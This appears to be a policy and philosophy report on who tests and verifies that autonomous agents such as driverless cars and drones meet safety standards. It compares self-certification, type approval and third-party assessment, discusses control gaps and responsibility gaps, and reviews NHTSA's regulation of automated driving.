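# Who verifies that an artificial agent is under control: manufacturer testing and regulatory standards

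## Standards, tests and checks: the background

Regulators usually decide what a driverless car, an autopilot or an AI model must be able to do, and the company that builds it usually runs most of the tests. Somebody must then decide whether the results are good enough. Who does this, and who is held responsible if nobody does, varies greatly between products.

A company that wants to run driverless cars in North Carolina or Georgia needs no permit. It registers the cars as fully autonomous, insures them, and itself certifies that they comply with federal vehicle standards and state traffic law. California requires permits from two agencies before the company can carry passengers, one for the vehicle and its technology and one for the passenger service. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared ten American jurisdictions in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*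 and noted that the federal standards do not explicitly cover fully driverless systems. A company in North Carolina can therefore truthfully certify everything the law requires before anyone outside the company has examined how its cars drive.

### Artificial agents and control gaps

An artificial agent is a human-made thing that decides and acts on its own, such as a driverless car. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) also counts corporations, universities and states, since a company's procedures can produce a decision that none of its members supports. This report is mainly about machines and AI systems, many of which are only partly autonomous. A drone, for example, may find its own way around obstacles but depend on a human operator for its goals. A fully autonomous machine has no operator, but it still has designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators, whom Veluwenkamp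 and Hindriks call enablers. In this report, "manufacturer" means whoever builds the agent and puts it into use, including AI developers.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a person has moral control when she can recognise moral reasons and act on them. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a machine is under control when somebody can stop it. A driver with moral control sees a child near the kerb, understands why that matters, and slows down. Philosophers mostly doubt that a car can recognise a moral reason, but engineers can build one that slows down as if it did, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call emulating moral control. An agent has a control gap when its actual control over what it does is less than the moral control it ought to have or, if it is a machine of this kind, ought to emulate.

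How much control an agent should have depends on risk. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argued that engineers should build such machines to a morally acceptable level of risk. According to a later paper, an agent has a control gap if and only if the risks it poses to others are morally unacceptable. The paper's example is a drunk driver, who exposes other people to too much risk from the moment he pulls out, whether or not he hits anyone. A sober, careful driver dazzled by the sun may cause a terrible accident without having had a control gap. An agent can therefore have a control gap for years without causing an accident, so a clean record does not prove that there is no gap.

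It is also not enough for a machine to make fewer mistakes than people do. In reply to critics who thought they were proposing this standard, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human, whose ordinary failings we forgive. They do not say how much lower. That is a minor fault in a philosophical definition, but a regulator has to pick a figure, or at least wording that somebody can apply.

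On this account, human intervention is only one of four ways to close a control gap. Engineers might, in principle, turn the machine into a full moral agent. They can give its operators "meaningful human control", which requires people who understand how the machine works and can influence it in time. The other two ways are to put safety barriers in or around the machine and to limit where and when it may operate. Both reduce the risk, and therefore the amount of control the machine needs. A light, slow robot inside a fence may have no control gap even if nobody is watching it, while a car with a supervisor and a working brake pedal may have a large one. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* describes how people who oversee a reliable automated system tend to become complacent and lean on its output, so the ability to step in helps only to the extent that they are paying attention.

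Veluwenkamp and Hindriks place the duty to prevent control gaps on the enablers. Discharging it takes several distinct kinds of work.

### Five tasks

Somebody has to set the standard, which states what the agent must achieve. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a water pipe to illustrate two kinds of standard. A performance standard gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test it. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter. Carnahan and Phelps recommend performance standards where possible, because a manufacturer can then use steel or a material not yet invented. They also warn against standards that miss their purpose. If the aim is to stop coffee pots from electrocuting people, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not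 achieve it. Vehicle standards that cover brakes and lights but not the driving have the same defect once software drives the car, so an agent can meet every standard that applies to it and still have a control gap.

Testing produces evidence about how the agent behaves. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines it as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A test report might record that a car braked from a given speed in 31 metres. Verification is judging whether the evidence shows that the standard is met, such as whether 31 metres on a dry track satisfies a standard meant for all weathers. An accurate test report can fail verification if, for instance, the tester used a prototype that differs from the car on sale, or ran the test twice when twenty runs were necessary.

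Authorising use means giving permission, which California does in stages, with different permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Authorisation can follow verification but does not have to. In North Carolina, for example, permission is implicit in the state's general law. Surveillance continues once the agent is in service, through crash reports, inspections, samples bought on the open market and, when something is wrong, recalls. Carnahan and Phelps describe this surveillance as a way of keeping an earlier finding valid, which matters more for a product that changes after sale than for one that does not, such as a pipe.

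### Four arrangements

In each arrangement below, the regulator sets or adopts the standard and keeps some power to act once the product is in use. The arrangements differ in who checks that the product meets the standard before then.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who verifies | Permission before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | None needed |
| Type approval | Manufacturer or a test body | Public authority | Authority approves the design |
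| Delegated certification | Mostly the manufacturer | Manufacturer's staff, on the regulator's behalf | Regulator, relying on their findings |
| Third-party assessment | Manufacturer or the outside body | Outside body | Depends on the law; its certificate may be a condition of sale |

Car manufacturers in the United States self-certify safety by attaching a label declaring that the car meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests cars and investigates defects afterwards. For emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency must issue a certificate before anyone may sell a new vehicle (Deka and Sarkar, 2026, *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*). The same product can therefore fall under both arrangements, because lawmakers chose one separately for each hazard.

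Carnahan and Phelps advise that a supplier's own declaration is suitable when a product that fails the standard would do little harm, when penalties are adequate, or when somebody can remove bad products from the market. A driverless car might meet the last two conditions, but it is hard to see how it meets the first.

Under type approval, unlike self-certification, a public authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it, but the authority can do so without running the tests itself. In Japan the transport ministry reviews sample vehicles and documents and audits the manufacturer's quality control. On 3 June 2024 it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had acknowledged irregularities in their applications. Toyota said it had tested seven models by methods that differed from the government's standards. Japan also delegates some inspection. Once the ministry has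 approved a type, the manufacturer inspects each finished car and issues a certificate instead of presenting the car to the state. In full delegated certification, the regulator goes further and authorises the manufacturer's own employees to make findings about the design on its behalf.

Deka and Sarkar collected thirteen failures of compliance documents in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024, and found that routine verification had uncovered none of them. Their count does not measure how often verification fails, because the cases are all public scandals, and a falsified report that a reviewer sent back would probably never have become one. The cases do show that an approval stamp is weak evidence that somebody examined the documents behind it. Japan has since added tests on samples of production vehicles, starting in April 2026.

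Third-party assessment is done by a body that is neither the manufacturer nor the regulator. For example, private certification bodies approved by the US Federal Communications Commission certify radio transmitters, then obtain samples from suppliers or shops, check them and report to the commission every year. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who works on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control is doing a first-party check, just as an employee would be. The vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and covers conflicts of interest separately, under impartiality, so a laboratory can be independent of a manufacturer and still depend on its fees for income.

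### A worked example: drones over people

The American rules for flying small drones over people are a small example of the division of labour, because their main requirement is a number. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) allowed routine flights over people without a special waiver, subject to conditions. The current text, in eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), sorts drones into four categories.

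Drones of 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) or less fall into Category 1 if they have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. According to the FAA's *OOP Executive Summary* (2021), they need neither an accepted test method nor a declaration. A Category 2 drone must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 14.9 joules) of kinetic energy on impact, which is the energy of a one-pound weight after an eleven-foot fall. For Category 3, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (about 33.9 joules). Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate from the FAA.

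The limit concerns the injury, which is not the same thing as the energy the drone carries. Suppose a drone with a mass of 1 kilogram strikes somebody at 10 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed:

½ × 1 × 10² = 50 joules

That is more than three times the Category 2 figure, but the drone might still qualify, because a plastic frame that bends or breaks can transfer less of its impact energy than a rigid object would. A test method from the standards body ASTM compares the two. The aviation authority sets the impact energy for the rigid object, the tester measures the effects of both impacts, and the drone passes if its results are lower.

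The FAA set the limits but did not prescribe one official test. An applicant may propose a "means of compliance", which can be a test, analysis or inspection, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. In December 2024 the FAA accepted a method written at Virginia Tech, a university, and left applicants free to propose others (FAA, 2024). The applicant, often the manufacturer, then applies an accepted method and sends the FAA a declaration that the drone meets the limit and has no safety defects. Pilots may not fly the drone over people as a Category 2 or 3 drone until the FAA has accepted that declaration.

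In the declaration, the applicant must identify itself, the drone model, the serial numbers and the test method. It does not have to include test results, though the FAA may require further information. The applicant keeps the supporting evidence, produces it on request, and must let inspectors examine its facilities and witness tests. If the FAA finds a safety issue that the applicant has not resolved, it can propose to rescind its acceptance and give the applicant 30 days to reply, or rescind it immediately in an emergency. Under these rules, the FAA reviews the test method closely but leaves the applicant to judge the drone itself. This is close to self-certification, except that the FAA can refuse at two points before the first flight.

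Category 3 also shows how limits on use can substitute for limits on the machine. It allows for more severe injuries, so pilots may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over a closed site where everyone knows a drone may pass overhead. Elsewhere, they may not keep the drone above anyone unless that person is taking part in the flight or is under cover.

None of this measures how well a drone flies. A drone that navigates badly could still meet the energy limit, because the limit is meant to make a crash less harmful, and a human pilot remains in command. This approach is less useful once the drone is out of the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA's separate rule for such flights, Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline. The US Government Accountability Office had also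 found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Avoiding those collisions depends on how the drone responds to an approaching plane, which an energy limit does not test.

### Why driving is harder to test

A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, nearly ten thousand times the Category 2 figure. Padding will not make that harmless, so the car has to avoid hitting people. The standard therefore has to specify behaviour, with something like "drives competently".

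That phrase is hard to apply. A regulator can break it down into manoeuvres such as stopping at a red light or giving way to an ambulance, but a car may pass every listed item and fail at one that nobody listed. The regulator can instead leave the requirement general, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows, and an inspector then relies on professional judgement. In that case, whoever verifies the car also sets part of the standard.

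Even a precise standard is hard to verify when the failures it limits are rare. Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious failure per million miles. If a car fails with probability *p* on each mile, independently of the others, the chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* of one in a million, that chance falls to 5 per cent at about three million miles. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit therefore needs about three million miles without a serious failure. If the limit is one failure per hundred million miles, the tester needs about 300 million. This calculation holds only if the test miles resemble the miles customers will drive, and miles driven in sunny suburbs are poor evidence of how a car will perform in a snowstorm. Ahsan and colleagues argue that driving software needs specialised evaluation partly because of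 such edge cases and partly because a trained system may not generalise to new situations.

Software updates make verification harder. A drone's frame will hit as hard next month as it does today unless somebody modifies it, but a manufacturer can change how a whole fleet of cars drives overnight. Ahsan and colleagues argue that periodic certification cannot keep track of such changes. Strictly, three million miles without an incident are evidence only about the software version that drove them. Deciding how much of that evidence applies to the next version means judging what the engineers changed, and the people best placed to judge that are employed by the manufacturer.

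Regulators outside the United States have responded by asking for several kinds of evidence at once. Ahsan and colleagues see these regulators' rules converging on tests built around traffic scenarios, approval only for the conditions a system was designed for, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Assessing all of these takes judgement, so the result may depend on who does the review. Honest reviewers of the same driving evidence can disagree about whether the scenarios were the right ones, how far to trust a simulation, or whether a recent update changed anything important. The choice of assessor matters little for a drone impact test, because honest laboratories that run the same test on the same drone should get much the same result.

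## Who owes the duty to check

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the enablers' duty to prevent control gaps the duty of moral control. They do not say which enabler must review the test results and decide whether the agent is safe enough, so their account needs extending to assign that task.

### The duty of moral control

A driver has first-order obligations, such as not running over cyclists. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the duty of moral control a second-order obligation, because it is a duty to be in a position to fulfil the others. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin. For example, somebody who has to drive at six in the morning should stop drinking well before midnight, although no traffic rule covers the night before. An adult owes this duty for her own conduct, but because a car cannot have obligations, its enablers owe the duty for it.

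Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a control gap latent while it has not yet led to a mistake, and enablers have already breached their duty at that stage. A manufacturer that sells a car unable to detect cyclists in the rain has failed its duty on the day of the sale, even if it doesn't rain for a year. If the duty began only with the first accident, nobody would have a reason to check beforehand.

The paper divides the work only roughly. Designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how the agent is built, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. The paper has one sentence on testing: "Although regulators set the standards, manufacturers are often involved in testing as well." This describes common practice, not a duty for manufacturers to test or permission for a regulator to rely on what they report.

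Two of the paper's examples come closer to verification. In an imagined factory, safety officers and facility managers overlook some crucial safety measures and a machine injures a worker. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks excuse the people running the machines, because it was the enablers' job to put the measures in place and verify them. Elsewhere they suggest that an online casino might need a certificate from a security testing company. They give no principle for choosing between verification by staff, as in the factory, and by an outside firm, as in the casino.

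*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes designers responsible for an AI system's architecture, deployers for the setting where they place it, and operators for verification. This division may suit software whose output a person reads before acting on it, but a fully driverless car has no operator, so nobody would be responsible for verification.

### Direct and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set three conditions for blaming someone: she is a moral agent, she did the thing or caused it, and she knew or should have known that it was wrong. Even then, she may have a justification, such as a more important obligation, or an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that was not her fault. Their account exempts small children and today's machines because both lack moral control.

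A person can still be to blame because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have left the car at home. Someone else may also be to blame, such as a person who sabotaged your car before you crashed. For machines, this means that enablers are directly to blame for a control gap and indirectly to blame for the harm it causes. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp had already included regulators, along with designers, developers and manufacturers, among those who can bear the indirect blame.

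Operators complicate this because they contribute directly to what an agent does. Many machines still have operators, and so do companies, where they are the employees who do the everyday work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks excuse operators when a control gap they could not remove caused their mistakes, for example when bad management leaves staff short of supplies.

Operators and enablers can both be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. According to Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, the National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both the driver and Uber, and prosecutors later charged the driver. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites a related danger that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human bears the responsibility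 for a failure she had limited control over. A safety driver who ignores the road has done something wrong, but that does not settle whether the company had good grounds for relying on one person's attention.

### From a duty to a check

The following argument goes further than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do, and they might not accept all of it.

1. Enablers must make sure that their agent has no control gap.
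2. Nobody can make sure of that without good evidence that the agent has the required level of control.
3. The manufacturer is best placed to produce this evidence, because it has access to the agent and knows how it works. The regulator is better placed to judge it, because it has legal authority and does not profit from the sale.
4. Someone who owes a duty may have others do the work, but still has to answer for whether they did it properly.
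5. A regulator may therefore leave testing to the manufacturer, but both remain answerable for whether somebody competent and sufficiently independent judged the results.

The starting point comes from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, and it is easier to accept for manufacturers than for regulators. A regulator that can keep a car off the road, or confine it to dry weather, has some control over how much risk the public bears, even though an official might say that her only duty is to apply the law as written. If the legislature has given the regulator no such power before sale, the regulator cannot be at fault for failing to use it, and the legislators have to answer for that arrangement.

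Manufacturers need evidence that there is no control gap because their duty is to *ensure* that there is none. A manufacturer that skips all testing and happens to build a safe car has no control gap, but it has not met this duty because it did nothing to ensure that result. It would also have no defence if a gap later emerged, because it should have known what tests would have revealed. No manufacturer can be certain that there is no gap, and how much evidence it needs depends on the risk. The maker of a slow robot behind a fence needs far less than the maker of a car.

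The claim about who is best placed has exceptions. A manufacturer may not understand a component that it bought from a supplier. A regulator may lack engineers, or may lose its independence from the company, as can happen under delegated certification, which the Federal Aviation Administration used with Boeing. An outside laboratory might have both the skill and the independence. The argument is therefore compatible with verification by someone other than the regulator, and even with self-certification for a product that could do little harm, though the regulator or legislature would have to defend that choice.

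The argument depends mainly on the claim that someone who delegates a duty must still answer for it. A landlord who owes her tenants safe wiring can hire an electrician. If he secretly does bad work, she may not be to blame, but she still has to say whom she hired, what she asked for and whether she saw a certificate. She can therefore be answerable without being blameworthy. *Where Accountability Lives* uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which someone is accountable when she must explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question her, pass judgement and impose consequences. The manufacturer's forum might be the regulator, and the regulator's might be a legislature or a court.

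A regulator that keeps the power to approve cars, or to order them off the road, still has a duty to check them, and so does a company that goes on selling them. People can sometimes give up a duty. A landlord who sells a house no longer owes the tenants safe wiring, because she no longer controls the house. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI practitioners, describes how companies shift blame onto others through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but it does not give the customer the test data she would need to explain it.

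### One crash, four histories

A driverless car might turn right at dusk in heavy rain and hit a cyclist because its software misclassified her lamp as a reflection on the wet road. If the manufacturer had tested the model and the regulator had approved it, the blame would depend on what happened before the approval.

**The manufacturer hid a result.** In 400 test runs in the rain, the car failed to detect 12 cyclists, and a manager left those runs out of the file. The manager and whoever went along with him are directly to blame for the control gap and indirectly for the injury. An engineer who reported the failures and objected to the sale may have done all she could. The regulator has an excuse if it could not reasonably have found out. The excuse is weaker if it had the right to see the raw data and never used it, or if the file contained no tests in the rain and nobody asked why.

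Had the company never run the tests, it would have known less, but only because it chose not to look. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer who ignored evaluation results for profit much like one who had run no evaluations. The two scenarios also differed in how much agency the AI had, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that ordinary people would not accept "we never tested it" as much of a defence.

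**The manufacturer tested honestly against a lax standard.** The standard required tests in daylight on dry roads, and the car passed them all. If the regulator should have known better, it is to blame for letting the car drive in rain without requiring tests in rain. Complying with the standard does not clear the manufacturer, because its duty was to prevent a control gap and the standard was only an attempt to describe one. If its engineers suspected that wet roads confused the sensors, they should have tested for that or kept the car off the road in bad weather. An outside verifier whose only task was to compare the results with the standard would also have passed the car.

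**The regulator approved the application without reading it.** The manufacturer had disclosed the 12 misses deep in a long file with a fair summary on top, but the official who approved it read neither. The manufacturer is still to blame, because it knew about the weakness and sold the car anyway, and disclosing the weakness did not fix it. The regulator is also to blame, because it had the evidence and the power to refuse.

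The official may have an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count states as artificial agents, and their account of badly run organisations fits a government agency quite well. If her managers gave her thirty such files a week, the agency itself had a control gap, and the managers who set the workload are the ones to blame. But suppose she would have approved the car even after reading everything. Then her failure to read made no difference to the cyclist, and it is hard to blame her for the injury on that ground. She still failed in her duty to check, and would have even if the car had never hit anyone.

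**Everyone was diligent.** The standard covered rain, the manufacturer tested extensively and honestly, and a competent reviewer read all of the results. The crash came from a combination of lamp, angle and puddle that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If the overall risk was acceptable, there was no control gap and nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a careful driver has an accident after being dazzled by the sun.

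But the risk might have been too high without anyone being able to tell. A test designed to give 95 per cent confidence will still pass one in twenty of the cars whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, and some whose rate is slightly above it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to "a failure on the part of its enablers". That seems too strong, because their own list of excuses includes ignorance that is nobody's fault, so there can be a control gap for which no one is to blame. Once the enablers know about the crash, though, they have to investigate and correct the fault. Ignorance would not excuse a second crash of the same kind, because they could have foreseen it.

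The cyclist may still have a claim to compensation. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts being struck by lightning with being struck by an autonomous drone, which somebody knowingly chose to fly. The law can make that person pay without finding that she did anything wrong. The manufacturer and the regulator must also still explain their conduct, though in this version of the case they have a good explanation.

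### Many hands and unreadable evidence

Real products involve far more people than the imagined crash. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a car whose driver relies on an automated system from one company, digital systems from another and machine learning from a third. Some of the data comes from other drivers' journeys, and separate agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each party might act wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that the more often this happens, the less reason anyone has to be careful.

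This problem of many hands is older than AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) lists some of those involved: a crew member who had gone to sleep and left the doors open, a person who had not checked the doors, and designers who had not fitted warning lights. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out each person's share. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposedly new responsibility problem with AI reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency.

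If so, part of the remedy is to decide beforehand who checks what. Three engineers may separately sign off the sensors, the software and the brakes without anyone having signed off the whole car. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a formal result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups whose members each judge the options against several criteria. Such a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person determines the outcome. Approving a car is not quite that kind of procedure, but the result suggests that clear responsibility requires someone with the power to refuse approval even when everyone else would grant it. Without that power, or without access to the evidence, the person who signs only takes the blame when something goes wrong.

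A regulator with the power to check an artificial agent still seems a poor choice of judge if it cannot understand the evidence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that learning systems can be opaque to regulators and even to their designers. They also describe a gap in public accountability that opens when discretion moves from officials to technical experts, often at private companies whose work the public cannot easily examine.

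The regulator can instead hire experts, demand evidence in a form it can assess, or allow the car only on roads where the uncertainty matters less. It can also refuse approval, although lives will be lost if the car would have saved them. It cannot defend an approval that implies a judgement nobody made. Hiring experts works less well where nearly everyone who understands the technology works for the companies that build it, because the regulator gains knowledge but loses some independence.

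### Whether anyone is responsible at all

Some philosophers doubt that someone is always to blame, however well the work is divided. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out an argument that Andreas Matthias made in 2004. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we trace the fault to its designers or owners, who control how it operates. A machine that learns from experience may do things that none of them programmed or could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines, which he thought it could not do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, but concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, because the laws of war require that someone can be.

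Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. Somebody can therefore be blamed, which contradicts the definition.

The argument is valid, but it defeats only that definition. Sparrow could coherently drop the claim that blame is fitting and say instead that it is wrong to release a dangerous machine unless someone is in a position to answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly want there to be "a place to turn to" when things go wrong.

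A better reply to Matthias is that an enabler does not have to predict each thing a machine does. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Likewise, a manufacturer can measure how often its car fails to detect cyclists without predicting each failure. If it cannot estimate even that rate, it knows that it cannot, and people can blame it for selling the car anyway. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted. Those developers may be blameless for the error but still at fault for having had no idea how common such errors would be. Matthias's worry applies more strongly to a machine that keeps learning after the tests, because the test results then describe an earlier version of it.

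*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about governing groups of people and AI agents. It places fatalists like Matthias at one end of a continuing debate in which others propose ways to repair or share responsibility.

MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, accept that the gap is real and think that talk of acceptable risk conceals it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have answered one of the paper's objections, about machines that merely make fewer mistakes than people, but another is harder to answer. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong, and her good record does not make the wrong an accident. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke see no reason to treat machines differently.

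The employee is better compared with the car's builders than with the car, which is not a moral agent and cannot commit a wrong. Suppose the builders know about a specific fault, such as the lamp in the rain, and sell the car anyway because its average record is excellent. That record does not excuse them if they could have fixed the fault at reasonable cost. Whoever verifies the car therefore has to look at individual failures as well as the overall rate.

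MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke propose holding the user responsible when the manufacturer has been neither reckless nor negligent. They consider the user of a robotaxi to be the transport company that chose to run it, not the passenger. That responsibility gives the company a reason to demand good evidence before it buys. It helps less when one company both builds the cars and runs the service, because there is no separate buyer to demand the evidence.

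Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had earlier proposed abandoning the concept of a responsibility gap. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) instead divides it into two more precise concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. A regulator that must approve a car but is not allowed to see the test data looks like a case of control misalignment.

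Epistemic gaps are another reason to check, and to keep records of the checks. The four versions of the crash would look identical to a witness at the junction. An investigator can tell them apart only if she can see which tests the manufacturer ran, what it sent to the regulator, and who read it. In *Autonomous systems should be fairer and more democratic*, an article from the University of Groningen, Veluwenkamp says that the people who shape autonomous systems must be able to account for how fairly those systems operate, and that at present they do not. He sits on the city of Groningen's ethics review committee for data and technology, so he has seen some of these decisions being made.

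## Driverless cars in the United States: the manufacturer certifies itself

Federal officials in the United States must approve an ordinary new car's emissions before it goes on sale, but not its safety. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some cars afterwards. Congress created this arrangement in 1966, when every car had a human driver and the states licensed those drivers. Driving software is part of the car but also does the driver's job, and no federal standard yet tests how well it drives.

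### From standard to recall

The process starts when NHTSA issues a standard. The law requires each standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. A federal appeals court read the requirement for objective terms strictly in 1972, when Chrysler challenged a rule on airbags and similar restraints. The rule relied on a crash-test dummy, and the court found the dummy's specification so loose that two laboratories could get different results from the same car. The court held that compliance must rest on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. Stopping distance is easy to measure this way, but it is harder to determine with instruments whether a car was right to edge past a parked van.

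The manufacturer then certifies the car. It does not have to run the test described in the standard, which NHTSA will use if it checks the car. It can use simulation or engineering analysis instead, provided it takes reasonable care. Under the U.S. Code, a company may not certify a car if, exercising such care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. This is close to the "knew or should have known" condition that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set for blame. The company fixes a permanent label to the car, and a dealer who holds the manufacturer's certificate and does not know of any violation has a defence if the car turns out not to comply.

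NHTSA does its own checks after the manufacturer has certified the vehicle. It buys some new vehicles and tests them against the standards, and it follows up complaints from owners, reports from police and notices from manufacturers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA's investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months. If NHTSA finds that a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect, it can require a recall, and the manufacturer must tell the owners and pay for the remedy. For driving software, the remedy is often an over-the-air update to the whole fleet.

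NHTSA can act on a safety defect even when a car violates no standard, and it relies on this power to deal with bad driving by software. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a company running automated cars in Texas, after a series of crashes. Covington (2026), a law firm that tracks the agency, reports that NHTSA questioned the software's competence at changing lanes, responding to other vehicles and responding to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A driving examiner would test all three skills before letting a teenager drive alone, but NHTSA asked about them only after the crashes.

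NHTSA learned of those crashes partly through an order it issued in 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order gives the agency far more information than it had before, but the first account of each crash usually comes from the company whose software was driving.

### A standard for brakes but not for braking

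The federal standards cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags, steering columns and much else. Most either help a driver avoid a crash or protect people during and after one. Nearly all are written for vehicles driven by a person.

Most of NHTSA's recent work on driverless cars has been to remove that assumption. In March 2026 it proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windshield wipers and defrosters, and the rule that a driver must be able to see which gear the car is in. In April it addressed the tyre information placard, which belongs on the driver's side, because a driverless car may not have a driver's side.

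NHTSA's brake proposal of June 2026 shows the limit of this work. It would drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but keep the same stopping distances. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), the change ensures that such vehicles can physically stop when commanded. Whether the software gives the command at the right moment is, in NHTSA's words, "an independent question". A car could therefore meet the stopping-distance requirement and still drive through a red light because its software never gave the command to brake.

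NHTSA makes a judgement before a vehicle enters commercial service only when a company applies for an exemption from a standard that its design violates. An exemption can cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. To grant one, NHTSA must generally conclude that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complies. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA approved the first such application for commercial robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Most robotaxis in service have kept their manual controls, so they need no exemption and get no federal review before carrying paying passengers, even when no human drives them.

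NHTSA also invites companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Since 2017, 33 companies have produced one, and 24 of these were public in March 2026. Readers can learn a good deal about a company's methods from a self-assessment, but the company chooses what to include and nobody is required to evaluate it.

### The search for a driving test

NHTSA has been considering a federal test of automated driving for at least six years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) invited comments on how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of these systems. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, wanted minimum performance standards and a requirement that somebody evaluate safety-critical information about systems still under development. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members made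 nearly all the cars and light trucks sold in the country, agreed with NHTSA that it was too soon to decide which new standards might be needed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that NHTSA was still analysing the comments.

A second attempt came in the last days of the Biden administration. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme in which companies would let the agency evaluate their vehicles and might receive exemptions in return. NHTSA withdrew it on 26 June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would have joined, and safety groups objected that a voluntary scheme would not go far enough. Both complaints seem fair, and a company with a weak system would have had the least reason to volunteer.

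The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, describes the aims of the current plan, "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and to assess each with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would account for where the software is meant to be the sole driver. For each competency, NHTSA would also choose some measures that predict safety outcomes and others that track those outcomes on the road. The agenda classes the plan as deregulatory because one national approach would spare companies from having to follow differing state laws, although the plan would also create the first federal requirements for how a car drives.

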